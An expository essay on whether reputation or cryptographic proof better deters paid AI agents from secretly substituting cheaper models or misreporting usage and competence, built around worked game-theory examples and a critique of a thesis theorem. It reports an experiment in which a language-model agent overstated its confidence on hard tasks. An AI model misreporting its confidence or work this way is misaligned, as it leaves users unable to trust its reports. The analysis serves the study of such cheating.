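# Reputation versus cryptographic verification as enforcement in repeated games between automated agents

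## Hidden shortcuts by paid agents and two ways to deter them

Reputation and cryptographic verification are two ways to keep a seller of computing work honest when the buyer cannot watch the seller work. Reputation deters cheating because a seller that cheats loses customers later. With cryptographic verification, the seller attaches to each result a proof that it ran the computation the buyer ordered, and the buyer refuses any result without one.

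The sellers are automated agents, programs that accept a task, carry it out and collect payment with little human supervision. Many are built on large language models. The buyer, or client, may be a person, a firm or another agent. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents to trade with one another faster than people can oversee. In one of their scenarios, a robot pays a second robot to do a nearby job, and the second robot buys information from a third agent to judge whether the price is fair. Some of the infrastructure for such markets already exists. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examines ERC-8004, a blockchain standard that pairs a registry of agents' identities with a registry of feedback about them. Each client must decide how much weight to give the feedback.

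Some jobs need neither reputation nor cryptographic proof, because the client can check the result directly. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, give mathematical proofs and formally verified code as examples. They place open-ended research at the other end of the scale, where the client must either trust whoever does the work or pay for laborious oversight. Jobs like this are the difficult ones, because a poor result can look much like a good one.

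### How a paid agent can cheat

An agent that sells inference runs a trained model on a client's input and returns the output. If the client pays for answers from a large, expensive model, the agent can run a small, cheap one instead and return its text under the large model's name. Passing off the output of a cheaper computation as the output of the one the client paid for is called computation substitution. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) attribute the difficulty of catching it to the interface (the API) through which clients usually buy inference, since a client typically sees only its own inputs and the returned outputs.

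The agent can cheat only some of the time. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a seller that sends only a fraction ρ of requests, called the substitution rate, to the substitute, so that no single response reveals the practice. A low ρ saves the seller less money but is harder to detect.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of substitution among "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of the 24 endpoints tested, 45.83% failed a fingerprint check, which compares an endpoint's answers with the characteristic patterns of known models. On MedQA, a medical question-answering benchmark, Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's official service and about 37% through the resellers. Fingerprints give only probabilistic evidence, and the paper does not claim to show what any operator intended. The audit also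 covered only three of the 17 resellers identified, in a grey market where most operators hide who they are. The figures show that substitution is a current problem, but they don't establish its rate among sellers at large.

Besides substitution in the work itself, the other way to cheat is misreporting, where an agent makes a false statement about its competence, costs, confidence or usage. Usage is the simplest case. Sellers of inference commonly charge by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and the same text can break into tokens in several ways. In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that produces "Damascus" as two tokens while the seller bills for four, so the client gets the right answer but pays double for it.

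Agents do more damage when they misreport their competence. Mittal (2026), in *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons*, imagines a planning agent that hires another agent to summarize the indemnification clauses of a contract. The hired agent advertises this skill but runs on a small model, and it returns a fluent summary that confuses which party indemnifies which. Such errors compound along a chain of subcontractors, so three agents that are each right 85% of the time produce a correct final result only about 61% of the time. Mittal also argues that clients who cannot tell good agents from bad ones will pay only for average quality, which drives the good ones out and lowers the average further. George Akerlof analyzed this problem, known as the market for lemons, in 1970.

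In most of this literature, "the agent" means the program together with the operator who profits from it, and the operator decides whether to cheat. But a language model can also give misleading reports without being instructed to. In an experiment in *The Confidence Game* (2026), a language-model agent had access to its true chance of success on each task and chose what confidence to report to the user. It reported high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks, where its true confidence was low.

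### A job with numbers

In the example used throughout, an agent sells an inference job for 1.00. Honest work costs the agent 0.80, which leaves a margin r of 0.20. Substituting a cheaper model saves s = 0.50, so the job costs the agent 0.30. The client values honest output at 1.50 and substituted output at 0.70.

| Per job | Honest work | Substituted work | No trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client's value | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
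| Agent's cost | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Agent's profit at a price of 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Client's gain at a price of 1.00 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Total value | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |

Total value is the client's value minus the agent's cost. The price cancels out because it only moves money from the client to the agent.

Suppose the two meet once and nobody checks the work. Cheating earns the agent 0.70 and honesty earns it 0.20, so it cheats. A client who foresees this expects to lose 0.30, so does not buy. Both parties end with nothing, although an honest trade would have created 0.70. The underlying problem is moral hazard, where one party can take a hidden action at the other's expense.

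A market can continue despite a good deal of cheating, because clients can tolerate some risk of it. A client gains 0.50 from honest work, and each percentage point of risk reduces that gain by 0.008 on average, so the client keeps buying until the chance of substitution passes 62.5%.

Welfare loss is the amount by which total value falls short of what honest work and the best allocation of jobs would give. Each substituted job loses the client 0.80 in value but saves the agent 0.50, so the welfare loss is 0.30 per job if agents' costs are counted and 0.80 if they are not.

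### Dealing more than once

In a repeated game, players repeat the same interaction, called the stage game, so how they act now can affect how others treat them later. According to *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2024), repetition can change behaviour only if players care enough about the future, learn enough about what others did, and would actually carry out the punishments they threaten.

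The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent puts on its next job relative to the present one. The job after next has weight δ², and so on, so all future honest work is worth 0.20 × δ/(1 − δ) to the agent in the example. At δ = 0.9 this is 1.80, so an agent certain to lose every future client if it cheated would not cheat for a one-time saving of 0.50. At δ = 0.5 future work is worth only 0.20, so the agent gains by cheating.

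A patient agent is one with δ near 1. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) treat δ as the probability that the business relationship survives another round. They use one round per day and values of δ from 0.92 to 0.98, so the relationship is expected to last about another 12 to 50 days. Interest at 5 to 10% a year would barely affect δ over a single day. An operator that may soon leave the market has a low δ and therefore little to lose by cheating.

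Punishment also requires somebody to find out that an agent cheated. Monitoring is perfect if others see the agent's action afterward, and imperfect if they see only a noisy signal of it. A wrong answer is a noisy signal because good models make mistakes and cheap models are often right. The false-alarm rate f is the probability of a bad signal when the agent was honest, and the detection rate d is the probability of a bad signal when it cheated. With 200 requests per audit, the statistical test in *API-TAIL* flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. In 13 of 16 settings, its detection rate was at least 69% against a seller that substituted another model on 10% of requests. These rates apply to a whole batch of requests, and a client with only one answer knows much less.

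Who sees the signal also matters. A long-run client buys repeatedly and can punish a cheat by leaving, while a short-run client buys only once and cannot punish later, though it can read the public record. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, analyse a firm that faces a new customer in every period. The firm does better with low effort in any one period, but a customer who expects low effort buys only the standard product, which leaves the firm worse off. Only the threat of punishment by future customers can discipline the firm, so those customers need some way to know what it did before.

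Reputation, a public record of past conduct on which future clients base their decisions, supplies that knowledge. Computer scientists usually use the word in a similar sense, to mean an aggregate of feedback on past transactions. Game theorists often mean the belief that clients form from such a record about what kind of seller they face, including the possibility that the seller is one that never cheats. The two senses are compatible, but the second matters more in the theory, because a small chance that a seller never cheats can change what behavior is profitable for an ordinary seller.

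### What a proof guarantees

Cryptographic verification means checking a proof that a stated computation produced a stated output. A cheater can forge such a proof only with negligible probability. Vu, Setty and colleagues, in *A hybrid architecture for interactive verifiable computation*, state the aim as convincing a client that a server's answer is correct with less work than running the computation would take. Otherwise, the client might as well run the computation itself. Sellers of inference often also need to protect models that are trade secrets. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* that zero-knowledge proofs can certify that a result came from the claimed computation without revealing the data or the model's parameters.

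Some of these proofs are what cryptographers call arguments, which hold only against a cheater with limited computing power, but the difference hardly matters to a client buying inference. A client that insists on a valid proof for the large model gets that model's output, regardless of the seller's past record, patience or identity. The proof does not show that the output is correct or that the agent was as competent as it advertised. Producing a proof for a large model also takes far more computing than running the model.

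A middle course is to check a randomly chosen fraction a of jobs, called the audit rate, for instance by running them again. The agent can also post a deposit in advance, called its stake, and forfeit some or all of it if an audit catches it cheating. This forfeiture is called slashing. A deposit makes a short-lived agent behave a little more like a patient one, since it has something to lose even if it plans to leave tomorrow.

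### The exact question

Guo's thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), proves that without verification, welfare loss in a one-shot market can grow in proportion to the number of jobs. It leaves open whether reputation in a repeated market would eliminate this loss or only reduce it. If agents substitute a shortcut on a fraction ρ of m jobs, the loss is proportional to ρm. In the running example, it is 0.30ρm after accounting for agents' costs. Over a million jobs, that is a loss of 15,000 at ρ = 5% and 3,000 at ρ = 1%. If ρ stays at 1%, the average loss remains 0.003 per job however long the market runs.

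Keeping ρ low can also cause losses. When clients punish an agent by refusing to buy, each refused job forgoes 0.70, and if the signals are noisy, clients will sometimes refuse an agent that did nothing wrong. Audits use computing power, and deposits tie up money. The average loss per job is therefore 0.30 times the substitution rate, plus 0.70 times the fraction of worthwhile jobs that clients refuse, plus whatever the market spends per job on enforcement. Reputation replaces verification only if this sum tends to zero as agents grow patient, that is, as δ approaches 1. If ρ settles at some positive level, reputation has only made cheating rarer. Reputation also falls short if ρ falls to zero but clients keep boycotting honest agents, because the refused jobs still cause losses.

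Researchers who have studied this problem, or older related problems in economics and cryptography, give four answers. Much of their disagreement is about what clients can observe, whether an agent can escape a bad reputation by changing its name, and whether language models respond to incentives as economic theory assumes.

- Reputation suffices: Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, present it as an effective alternative to verification authorities, because the business a cheat loses later can outweigh what it gains now.
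- Reputation leaves a permanent loss: when signals are noisy, punishments that deter cheating also fall on honest agents, and Wolitzky gives an example in which the resulting waste does not shrink as the players grow more patient.
- Agents should prove every computation, so that substitution fails on the first job as surely as on the last and nothing depends on δ.
- Occasional checks, backed by reputation or deposits, can deter cheating at a fraction of the cost of proof: Shang and colleagues design such a scheme for inference, and *Tempting the Agent* (2026) identifies conditions under which reputation alone is too weak and shows how financial penalties can change the agent's incentives.

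## The one-shot theorem behind the question

Guo's University of Hong Kong thesis raises the question of reputation after presenting a theorem about a market that assigns jobs once and then closes. Guo argues that such a market needs both a payment rule that makes agents report honestly and cryptographic proof that they did the work. According to the theorem, leaving out either one causes a loss that grows with the size of the market. Parts of the proof fail, but the claim that neither can replace the other still holds in a narrower form, which is what matters for reputation.

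### The marketplace

In Guo's model, n_a agents bid for m jobs. Job j is worth V_j to its client, between V_min and V_max, and requires a particular computation, such as running a named neural network. Each agent has a cost for each job and a competence q between 0 and 1, and the client receives V_j × q. A mechanism is a rule that assigns jobs and sets payments based on what agents report. The goal is to maximize the sum of V_j × q over all jobs.

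An agent that substitutes a cheaper computation on job j lowers the quality of its work by Δ_j, which costs the client V_j × Δ_j. Δ without a subscript is the smallest of these drops across all jobs. Under a good mechanism, the probability that an agent misreports its competence to win easier jobs is at most ε. The security parameter of the proof system is κ, and a substitution goes undetected with probability e^(−κ). Guo sets κ at 128 and, following cryptographic convention, evaluates this probability as 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−39).

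The theorem gives three bounds on the expected welfare loss. Ω(x) means at least some constant times x, and O(x) means at most some constant times x.

- Without verification, the loss is at least the sum of V_j × Δ_j over all jobs, which is Ω(mΔ).
- Without a mechanism for honest reporting, the loss is Ω(n_a·ε·V_max), even if clients verify every computation.
- With both, the loss is O((ε + e^(−κ))·V_max), an expression that contains neither the number of jobs nor the number of agents.

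### Why agents substitute when nobody can tell

The proof of the substitution bound starts from any mechanism under which agents bid honestly. Such a mechanism governs what an agent reports before the job, but not what it runs afterward. Since the client cannot tell the real computation from a cheaper substitute, the agent is paid the same for either and keeps what the substitute saves, so substituting is the better choice no matter what other agents do. If every agent substitutes on every job, the loss is at least m × V_min × Δ. In the running example, V_j × Δ_j is 0.80, so the loss over a million jobs is 800,000.

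Economists make the same prediction about credence goods, such as repairs or medical treatment, where the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) applies the standard model to competing experts who meet each customer only once, so reputation plays no part. Without an institution to restrain them, the experts do best by always giving the cheap treatment and charging the price of the expensive one. Customers foresee this but still buy because competition drives that price down to 3, and those with a serious problem are undertreated. Predicted total market income is 12, compared with 24 under better rules.

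The same thing can happen in the running example. A client who expects substitution won't pay 1.00 but will pay 0.50, knowing that the output will be poor. Client and agent each gain 0.20, and the market loses 0.30. Clients in Guo's model never refuse a job, so the theorem covers only the case where trade continues.

The loss of 0.80 per job also overstates the damage, because Guo's welfare measure leaves out the agents' costs. Counting them reduces the loss to 0.30. In other cases, the omission reverses the result. Suppose the cheap model's output were worth 1.20 instead of 0.70. Guo's measure would still show a loss of 0.30 per substituted job, but value net of costs would rise from 0.70 to 0.90, since the cheap model costs only 0.30 to run. The client could still complain of paying for one model and receiving another, but the remedy would be to sell the cheap model openly at a lower price.

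Leaving out costs distorts the benchmark too. The model's ideal allocation gives each job to the most competent agent available, however expensive. The measure also leaves out the overhead of proofs, which Guo elsewhere puts at about 128 times per verified job.

### What clients would need to learn

The substitution bound assumes that the client suffers a drop in quality but learns nothing from it, even on average over many jobs. That is, the detection rate d equals the false-alarm rate f, so a bad result is no more likely after cheating than after honest work.

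If d is even somewhat higher than f, payments can deter substitution in a single meeting. In *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), like Guo, study a seller that can secretly run a cheaper model. The client scores each response with an automatic evaluator, such as a set of software tests or another language model. It announces the payment for each score in advance, and the seller then chooses the model that earns it the most. Payments cannot be negative, so the client can withhold money but cannot fine the seller.

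Suppose the client in the running example pays b for a good score and nothing for a bad one. An honest agent earns (1 − f)·b − 0.80 on average, while a cheating agent earns (1 − d)·b − 0.30. Honesty is at least as profitable as cheating when (d − f)·b is 0.50 or more. With f = 0.1 and d = 0.6, b has to be at least 1.00. At b = 1.00, an honest agent receives 0.90 on average, which covers its cost of 0.80, and the client gets work worth 1.50. This arrangement works without a proof, even if neither side expects another job.

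A weaker signal makes honesty more expensive. If d is only 0.3, b has to be at least 2.50, and the average payment to an honest agent is 2.25, more than the work is worth. In this example the client can afford honesty only if the cheap model earns a good score at most two-thirds as often as the real one. When Saig and colleagues computed contracts for code-generation tasks, they also found that the payments depended on the models' relative success rates, not on how hard the task was. Their scheme requires both sides to know how often each model earns each score, and it requires an evaluator that rewards the quality the client cares about.

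As d approaches f, the required payment grows without limit, and at d = f, the case Guo's bound covers, no payment works. "Without verification" in the theorem therefore has to mean without information of any kind. The bound does not show that the information must come from a cryptographic proof, and a noisy test might be enough.

Clients of real inference services can often get at least that much. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to name a random number between 1 and 100. The distribution of answers is stable for a given model, and a substitute does not reproduce it exactly. Like other fingerprint checks, the test needs many requests, but it gives clients more information than Guo's model allows.

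### Misreporting and the joint bound

For a market that verifies computations but has no mechanism for honest reporting, Guo assumes that each agent misreports with probability ε and that a misreport sends a job worth at most V_max to the wrong agent. The expected loss across all n_a agents is then at most n_a·ε·V_max. To show that the loss can be this large, Guo constructs a market with n_a separate groups of jobs, each including one job worth V_max for which two candidates differ widely in competence. The agents misreport independently, and every misreport sends one of these jobs to the weaker candidate.

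The construction needs ε to be the rate at which agents misreport when no mechanism restrains them, but Guo defines it as the rate that remains when one does. Guo estimates ε from GTBench, a benchmark of strategic games, as the share of games in which a model fails to find its best move within a short planning horizon, plus a small allowance for preferences that change with the prompt. The estimate for GPT-4 is 0.157. This measures mistakes, so it doesn't limit how often an agent that profits from exaggerating its competence would do so on purpose.

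The joint bound combines proofs with an "obviously strategy-proof" mechanism, one in which the worst outcome of honesty is at least as good as the best outcome of lying at every decision, so that even an agent that plans only a step or two ahead can see that honesty pays. Guo reasons as follows:

1. The probability that at least one agent misreports is at most n_a·ε.
2. The probability that at least one substitution gets past the proof system is at most m·e^(−κ).
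3. The expected loss is therefore at most V_max·(n_a·ε + m·e^(−κ)).
4. This is O((ε + e^(−κ))·V_max).

The fourth step drops n_a and m, which is valid only if both are constants. But if they are constants, the losses in the other two bounds do not grow either. In a growing market, the proof holds only through the third line, whose strategic term, n_a·ε·V_max, equals the loss that Guo attributes to a market with no mechanism. With 100 agents and ε = 0.16, both are 16 times V_max. The theorem therefore does not show that the mechanism reduces misreporting, let alone that the combination is exponentially better than verification alone.

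Even the third line holds only if each misreport spoils only one job. An agent that wins ten thousand jobs through one false claim about its competence does far more damage. A second version of the proof in an appendix avoids the sums by assigning the probabilities ε and e^(−κ) to the market as a whole. It then caps the loss at V_max and describes this as the total value of the tasks, although m tasks can be worth m times V_max.

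The criticism of the joint bound does not apply to the substitution term. Proofs reduce that term from the order of mΔ to m·e^(−κ), which is about 3 × 10^(−33) for a million jobs at κ = 128.

The joint bound also holds if it is read as an average loss per job, where ε is the chance that any one job goes to the wrong agent and the loss from substitution is also an average. With Guo's illustrative values of ε = 0.16 and Δ = 0.1, and every job worth V_max, proofs lower the bound from 0.26 to 0.16 of V_max per job, which is a useful gain but far from an exponential one.

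The thesis gives conflicting values for the combined system's loss. In the text, Guo puts it at up to 0.16·V_max, almost all of it from misreporting. A figure illustrating the theorem, for 100 tasks and a Δ of 1%, shows a loss below 10^(−36) of V_max. The figure appears to omit misreporting, since the forgery term alone would give 100 × 2^(−128), or about 3 × 10^(−37). The same figure shows a market without verification losing about 10% of V_max, which is less than the text's upper bound of 16% for the combined system.

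Guo also assumes that the proof system's hash function behaves like a truly random function (the random oracle model), and uses this to argue that misreporting and forgery are independent events. The joint bound does not need independence, because the probability that at least one of two events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities, however the events are related. The assumption still matters for the security of Guo's proof system.

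### Checking only some of the jobs

Since proofs are expensive, Guo also considers verifying only a random fraction a of jobs. The bound then becomes (ε + (1 − a)·Δ + a·e^(−κ))·V_max. At a = 0.3, ε = 0.16 and Δ = 0.1, this comes to 0.23·V_max. Guo compares the remaining 0.77 with the 0.84 left under full verification and concludes that checking 30% of jobs keeps 92% of the benefit at 30% of the cost.

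Guo describes 30% as the checking rate that minimizes the loss, but the expression for the loss keeps falling as the rate, a, rises and is lowest when clients check everything. An intermediate rate can be best only if checking has a cost, which the expression omits. Guo's separate rule includes a cost and simplifies to a = 1/(1 + cost) when forgery is negligible. This gives a rate of 30% if the cost is about 2.3, but less than 1% if the cost is the 128-fold overhead of a proof.

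A more serious problem is the term (1 − a)·Δ, which counts a full loss for every unchecked job and none for the checked ones. Agents would behave that way only if they knew in advance which jobs the client would check. If the client draws the sample after the work is done, an agent has to choose between honesty and substitution without knowing, so the risk of a check applies to every job. The bound omits this deterrent effect, although Guo's procedure includes a penalty for agents that fail a check. Shang and colleagues state the usual condition for a single round, which is that substitution is unprofitable if the chance of a check times the amount forfeited is at least the saving. In the running example, a 30% chance of forfeiting 1.67 is enough to offset the saving of 0.50. Agents would then stop substituting on all jobs, including the 70% that nobody checks, and the loss would fall to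 the 0.16 attributed to misreporting.

### What reputation would have to change

Guo does not expect real markets to reach the worst case. In a remark after the theorem, Guo supposes that agents substitute on only a fraction ρ of jobs, which reduces the loss to Ω(ρmΔ). Guo says that ρ is lower when agents care about their reputation, when a task puts that reputation especially at stake, or when there are spot checks. Guo also warns against citing the theorem as a measure of what unverified markets actually lose.

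Guo's claim that some form of verification remains necessary as long as ρ is at least 1/m, meaning one substitution in the entire market, is too strong. At that rate, the total loss in the running example is 0.30 after costs, whether the market handles a thousand jobs or a million, and proving a million computations to save 0.30 would make no sense.

The thesis leaves the repeated market as an open problem, alongside questions about fairness constraints and preferences that drift over time. It is unresolved whether reputation would remove the loss term that grows with m or only lower ρ. Suppose 100 agents each get away with ten substitutions before clients desert them for good and honest agents take over their work. The market loses 300 in total after costs, however many jobs follow. If ρ instead settles at 1%, the market loses 3,000 on every million jobs.

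Repetition alone cannot produce that result in Guo's marketplace. When d equals f, cheating does not change an agent's public record on average, so it does not change the agent's expected future income either. Substitution then earns an extra 0.50 today and costs nothing later, so even the most patient agent gains by cheating on every job. Guo's remark that reputation lowers ρ therefore assumes that clients learn something about whether agents cheat. Reputation can deter cheating only if d exceeds f, and how much of the loss it can then remove depends on how clients respond to an imperfect signal.

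## The case that reputation is enough

Reputation works best when d = 1 and f = 0. Everyone then learns of a substitution before the next job, and nobody suspects an honest agent. Suppose clients in such a market buy from an agent while its record is clean and never again after one substitution, a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger. An agent that substitutes gains s once and gives up the margin r on every later job, which is worth δr/(1 − δ) today. Honesty therefore pays if

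s ≤ δr/(1 − δ), or equivalently δ ≥ s/(s + r).

In the running example, s is 0.50 and r is 0.20, so δ must be at least 0.50/0.70, or about 0.714. This threshold is low. If δ is the probability that the business lasts for another job, an agent meets it by expecting to handle at least 3.5 jobs on average, including the current one. Above the threshold there is no welfare loss, because no agent substitutes and clients never have to carry out their threat.

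The threat is credible because a client who expects substitution would lose 0.30 by paying 1.00, so refusing is in its interest even if it buys only once. Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* for two parties that repeatedly perform a contract and can each break it. Let R be a party's payoff per round when both comply, T its payoff from breaking the contract while the other complies, and P its payoff when both break it. Mutual compliance is an equilibrium if δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P) for each party. For the agent in the example, T is 0.70, R is 0.20 and P is 0, so the threshold is again 0.714.

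The threshold holds only if P is zero, meaning that an exposed cheat earns nothing afterward. A client who expects poor output might still pay 0.50 for it, and the agent would then earn 0.20, as much as from honest work. No value of δ would deter such an agent from cheating. P would be zero if, for instance, competition had driven the price of openly poor work down to its cost of 0.30.

### Why the agent needs a margin

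Competition among honest agents has the opposite effect. If it pushed the price of honest work down to 0.80, an agent would have no future profit to lose and would cheat however patient it was. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, prove this for firms whose customers all learn at once of any cheating. Such firms keep their promises only if the price is high enough that the profits they expect from future sales exceed the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler trace the idea to Adam Smith, who observed that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because of the metals in their care.

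*Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (Shapiro, 1980) calculates that the margin must equal the interest rate multiplied by the cost the seller could save by cutting quality. A discount factor of δ corresponds to an interest rate of (1 − δ)/δ per job, which gives the following prices in the running example.

| δ | Interest rate per job | Smallest margin that deters substitution | Price of honest work |
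|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 0.714 | 40% | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 11% | 0.056 | 0.856 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.805 |

Clients will pay at most 1.10 for honest work if they can buy the cheap model openly at 0.30 and gain 0.40, so the market for honest work disappears when δ is below 0.625.

The margin repays an agent for the loss it takes by doing its first job honestly, so it is not an excess profit. An agent without a record can charge only 0.30 for that job, since clients have no reason to expect good work. If it does the job honestly, it loses 0.50, which is exactly what the later margins are worth at that point. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) explains the premium in this sense as compensation to sellers for investing in a reputation.

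The margin moves money from client to agent, so it is not itself a welfare loss. The loss comes from clients who value honest work at more than 0.80 but less than the price, and so don't buy. Shapiro proves that prices approach those of a market with fully informed buyers as the interest rate falls to zero, so these lost trades also disappear as agents become more patient.

Slow detection raises the required margin. At δ = 0.9, the agent needs a margin of 0.186 if clients take three jobs to detect substitution and 0.262 if they take four, so a margin of 0.20 is enough in the first case but not the second. If clients notice only half of all substitutions but never raise a false alarm, the required margin doubles from 0.056 to 0.11.

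Klein and Leffler also raise the difficulty that a cheating firm may expand its output before its customers find out. At an interest rate of 5%, some price still keeps the firm honest unless it can increase its sales by more than 20 times. Manufacturers easily meet their condition, but at δ = 0.9 the limit is only nine times, which an agent that can rent more servers might reach.

### What patient players can sustain

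The grim trigger is one application of a much more general result, the folk theorem. If δ is close enough to 1, the repeated game has an equilibrium that delivers any average payoffs the players could achieve together, provided each player gets more than the others could hold it down to. Players follow an agreed plan, and if one departs from it, the others punish it for long enough to wipe out the gain. Honest trade in the running example meets the payoff condition because it gives the client 0.50 and the agent 0.20, while each can guarantee itself only zero.

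The folk theorem does not require a central record of everyone's conduct. In Benso (2025), *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, players can observe and message only their neighbors in a network. After a deviation, players pass the cheat's name from neighbor to neighbor, and each message includes a random number that helps them detect false accusations. Benso proves that the folk theorem holds if the network stays connected after the removal of any one player. Otherwise it can fail, because a player who is the only link between two groups can suppress or invent the news each group receives about the other. A market of agents that exchange references could therefore enforce honesty if news could reach every agent by at least two separate routes.

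Honest trade can be an equilibrium if the players are patient enough, but the folk theorem does not predict that they will trade honestly. An arrangement in which the agent substitutes on a fifth of jobs can also be an equilibrium, since the client still gains 0.34 on average and the agent earns 0.30.

### Noisy evidence

Clients of real agents rarely see a clear sign of substitution. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) extends the folk theorem to games in which everyone sees a public outcome that depends partly on chance. Its central condition is that, for any two players, a deviation by one must not produce the same distribution of outcomes as a deviation by the other, so that the players can tell the two apart statistically.

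Suppose a job passes through two agents, a researcher and a writer. The condition fails if the client learns only whether the final report is good or bad, because substitution by either agent looks the same. It holds if a cheap researcher tends to leave out facts, a cheap writer tends to garble them, and the client can tell these errors apart. In general, the condition is easier to meet when the client can distinguish more kinds of outcome.

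The condition matters because, if a bad outcome points to one player, the others can take future profit from that player and keep it, so punishment doesn't have to destroy any value. Suppose f = 0.1 and d = 0.6 in the running example. A bad signal is then 50 percentage points more likely after substitution, so it has to cost a patient agent about 1.00 in future profit to offset the saving of 0.50. Clients could impose this by paying only 0.80 for each of the next five jobs. An honest agent triggers the penalty on one job in ten and gives up 0.10 per job on average, which leaves it half its margin. The clients receive what the agent loses, and every job still gets done honestly. The opposing case starts with clients who can punish only by refusing to buy, because false alarms then destroy value.

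Clients can also reduce the noise by waiting to judge results over many jobs. Radner (1981), in *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship*, studied an employer who sees results but not effort, over a long but finite series of jobs. Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, showed that the employer and worker can come as close as they like to efficient behavior if both are patient enough. They do this through a review strategy, in which the employer adds up results over a long period instead of reacting to each one, then punishes the worker for a while if the total falls too far below what honest work would produce. After that, a new review begins.

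With f = 0.1, an honest agent produces about 10 bad signals in 100 jobs, with a standard deviation of 3. If clients allow up to 19, an honest agent fails about one review in 500. Each substitution adds half a bad signal on average, so an agent can substitute on about 18 jobs, or 18%, before its expected count reaches the limit. Over 10,000 jobs, the standard deviation is 30, and a limit of 1,090 allows about 180 substitutions, or 1.8%. Over a million jobs, the share falls to 0.18%. Longer reviews therefore push the rate of hidden cheating toward zero, but they require the agent to care about a punishment that may be a million jobs away.

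An agent that can follow its own count can also relax near the end of a lucky review, and once it is certain to fail it may as well cheat on every remaining job. A market operator could prevent this by keeping the count secret. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find that long secret reviews can reduce the loss, but that under a condition much like the one above, the loss still shrinks at the same power of 1 − δ as when everyone sees each signal and reacts to it at once.

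### A small chance of meeting an honest agent

The folk theorem allows so many equilibria that a defender of reputation needs some reason to expect a good one. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine gave one in 1989 for a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and can see all earlier play. The opponents think there is some chance, however small, that the long-lived player is committed to one course of action. If that player is patient enough, it earns nearly as much in every equilibrium as it would if its opponents were certain of the commitment.

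The proof limits how many times an agent that always works honestly can surprise its clients. In the running example, a client buys at 1.00 if it thinks the chance of honest work is at least 37.5%. Suppose clients start with a 1% belief that the agent never cheats. Each time they put the chance of honest work below 37.5% and the agent then works honestly, Bayes's rule multiplies their belief that it never cheats by at least 1/0.375, or about 2.67. Four such surprises raise that belief to at least 50%. A fifth would push it above 100%, which is impossible, so there can be at most four. For an initial belief μ and a threshold π, there can be at most ln μ/ln π surprises. Even with an initial belief of one in a million, the limit is only 14.

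Jurca and Faltings stress in their account of the lemma that clients only have to expect the agent to behave as if it were incorruptible, not become convinced that it is. An ordinary agent can therefore build the same reputation by imitating an incorruptible one.

But a client who refuses to buy never sees the honest work that would surprise it. The agent can solve this by offering an introductory price of 0.70, at which the client breaks even on substituted work. The agent then loses 0.10 per job on honest work, for at most four jobs. At δ = 0.99, its average profit is at least 0.188 per job, compared with 0.20 for an agent that everyone trusts from the start. At δ = 0.9, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.097.

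This result guarantees the agent a minimum profit but does not directly limit substitution. With perfect monitoring, though, an agent that substitutes even once reveals that it is not the committed type and loses that guarantee.

### Rationing claims

Misreporting needs a different remedy, because there may never be evidence that a particular statement was false. In 2007 Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein showed that linking many decisions together can make up for this lack of evidence, if each agent may make each kind of report only as often as it would be expected to be true.

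Suppose an agent is well suited to half of all jobs. It earns 0.20 on each of these and 0.05 on each of the others, where it needs more attempts. With no limit on claims, it will claim to be well suited to every job, because even a bad match earns it something. Now suppose a platform allows it 100 such claims per 200 jobs. Each claim it uses on a bad match leaves one fewer for a good match and reduces its earnings by 0.15, so it does best to tell the truth as far as the limit permits, even though the platform never checks a claim.

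Some false reports remain because the number of suitable jobs varies by chance. In 200 jobs, that number differs from 100 by about 5.6 on average, so the agent has to misdescribe about 2.8% of the jobs. In 20,000 jobs, the share falls to 0.28%.

The method requires the platform to know how often the claim should be true. If only 30% of jobs suit the agent, an allowance of 50% leaves plenty of room for exaggeration. The agent must also earn more on jobs that suit it, because an agent that profits most from bluffing would use its claims on the wrong jobs. Rationing only distinguishes among one agent's jobs, so it doesn't expose an agent that is bad at all of them.

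Blanchard and Jaillet (2024), in *Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Resource Allocation Without Monetary Transfers*, measure how fast the loss from misreporting can shrink. In each round, a planner gives a single resource to one of several agents, who report how much they value it and pay nothing. If there were only one round, they would all exaggerate. Over many rounds, the planner can promise each agent future benefit and reduce it when the agent claims a large share now. Artificial currency budgets work on the same principle, and food banks already use them. The table gives the average shortfall per round from the ideal allocation, omitting constant factors and, in the last column, logarithmic ones.

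| How agents value the resource | Discounted future | T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Any bounded values | At most √(1 − δ) | At most 1/√T |
| A few fixed levels, ties rare | √(1 − δ) | 1/√T |
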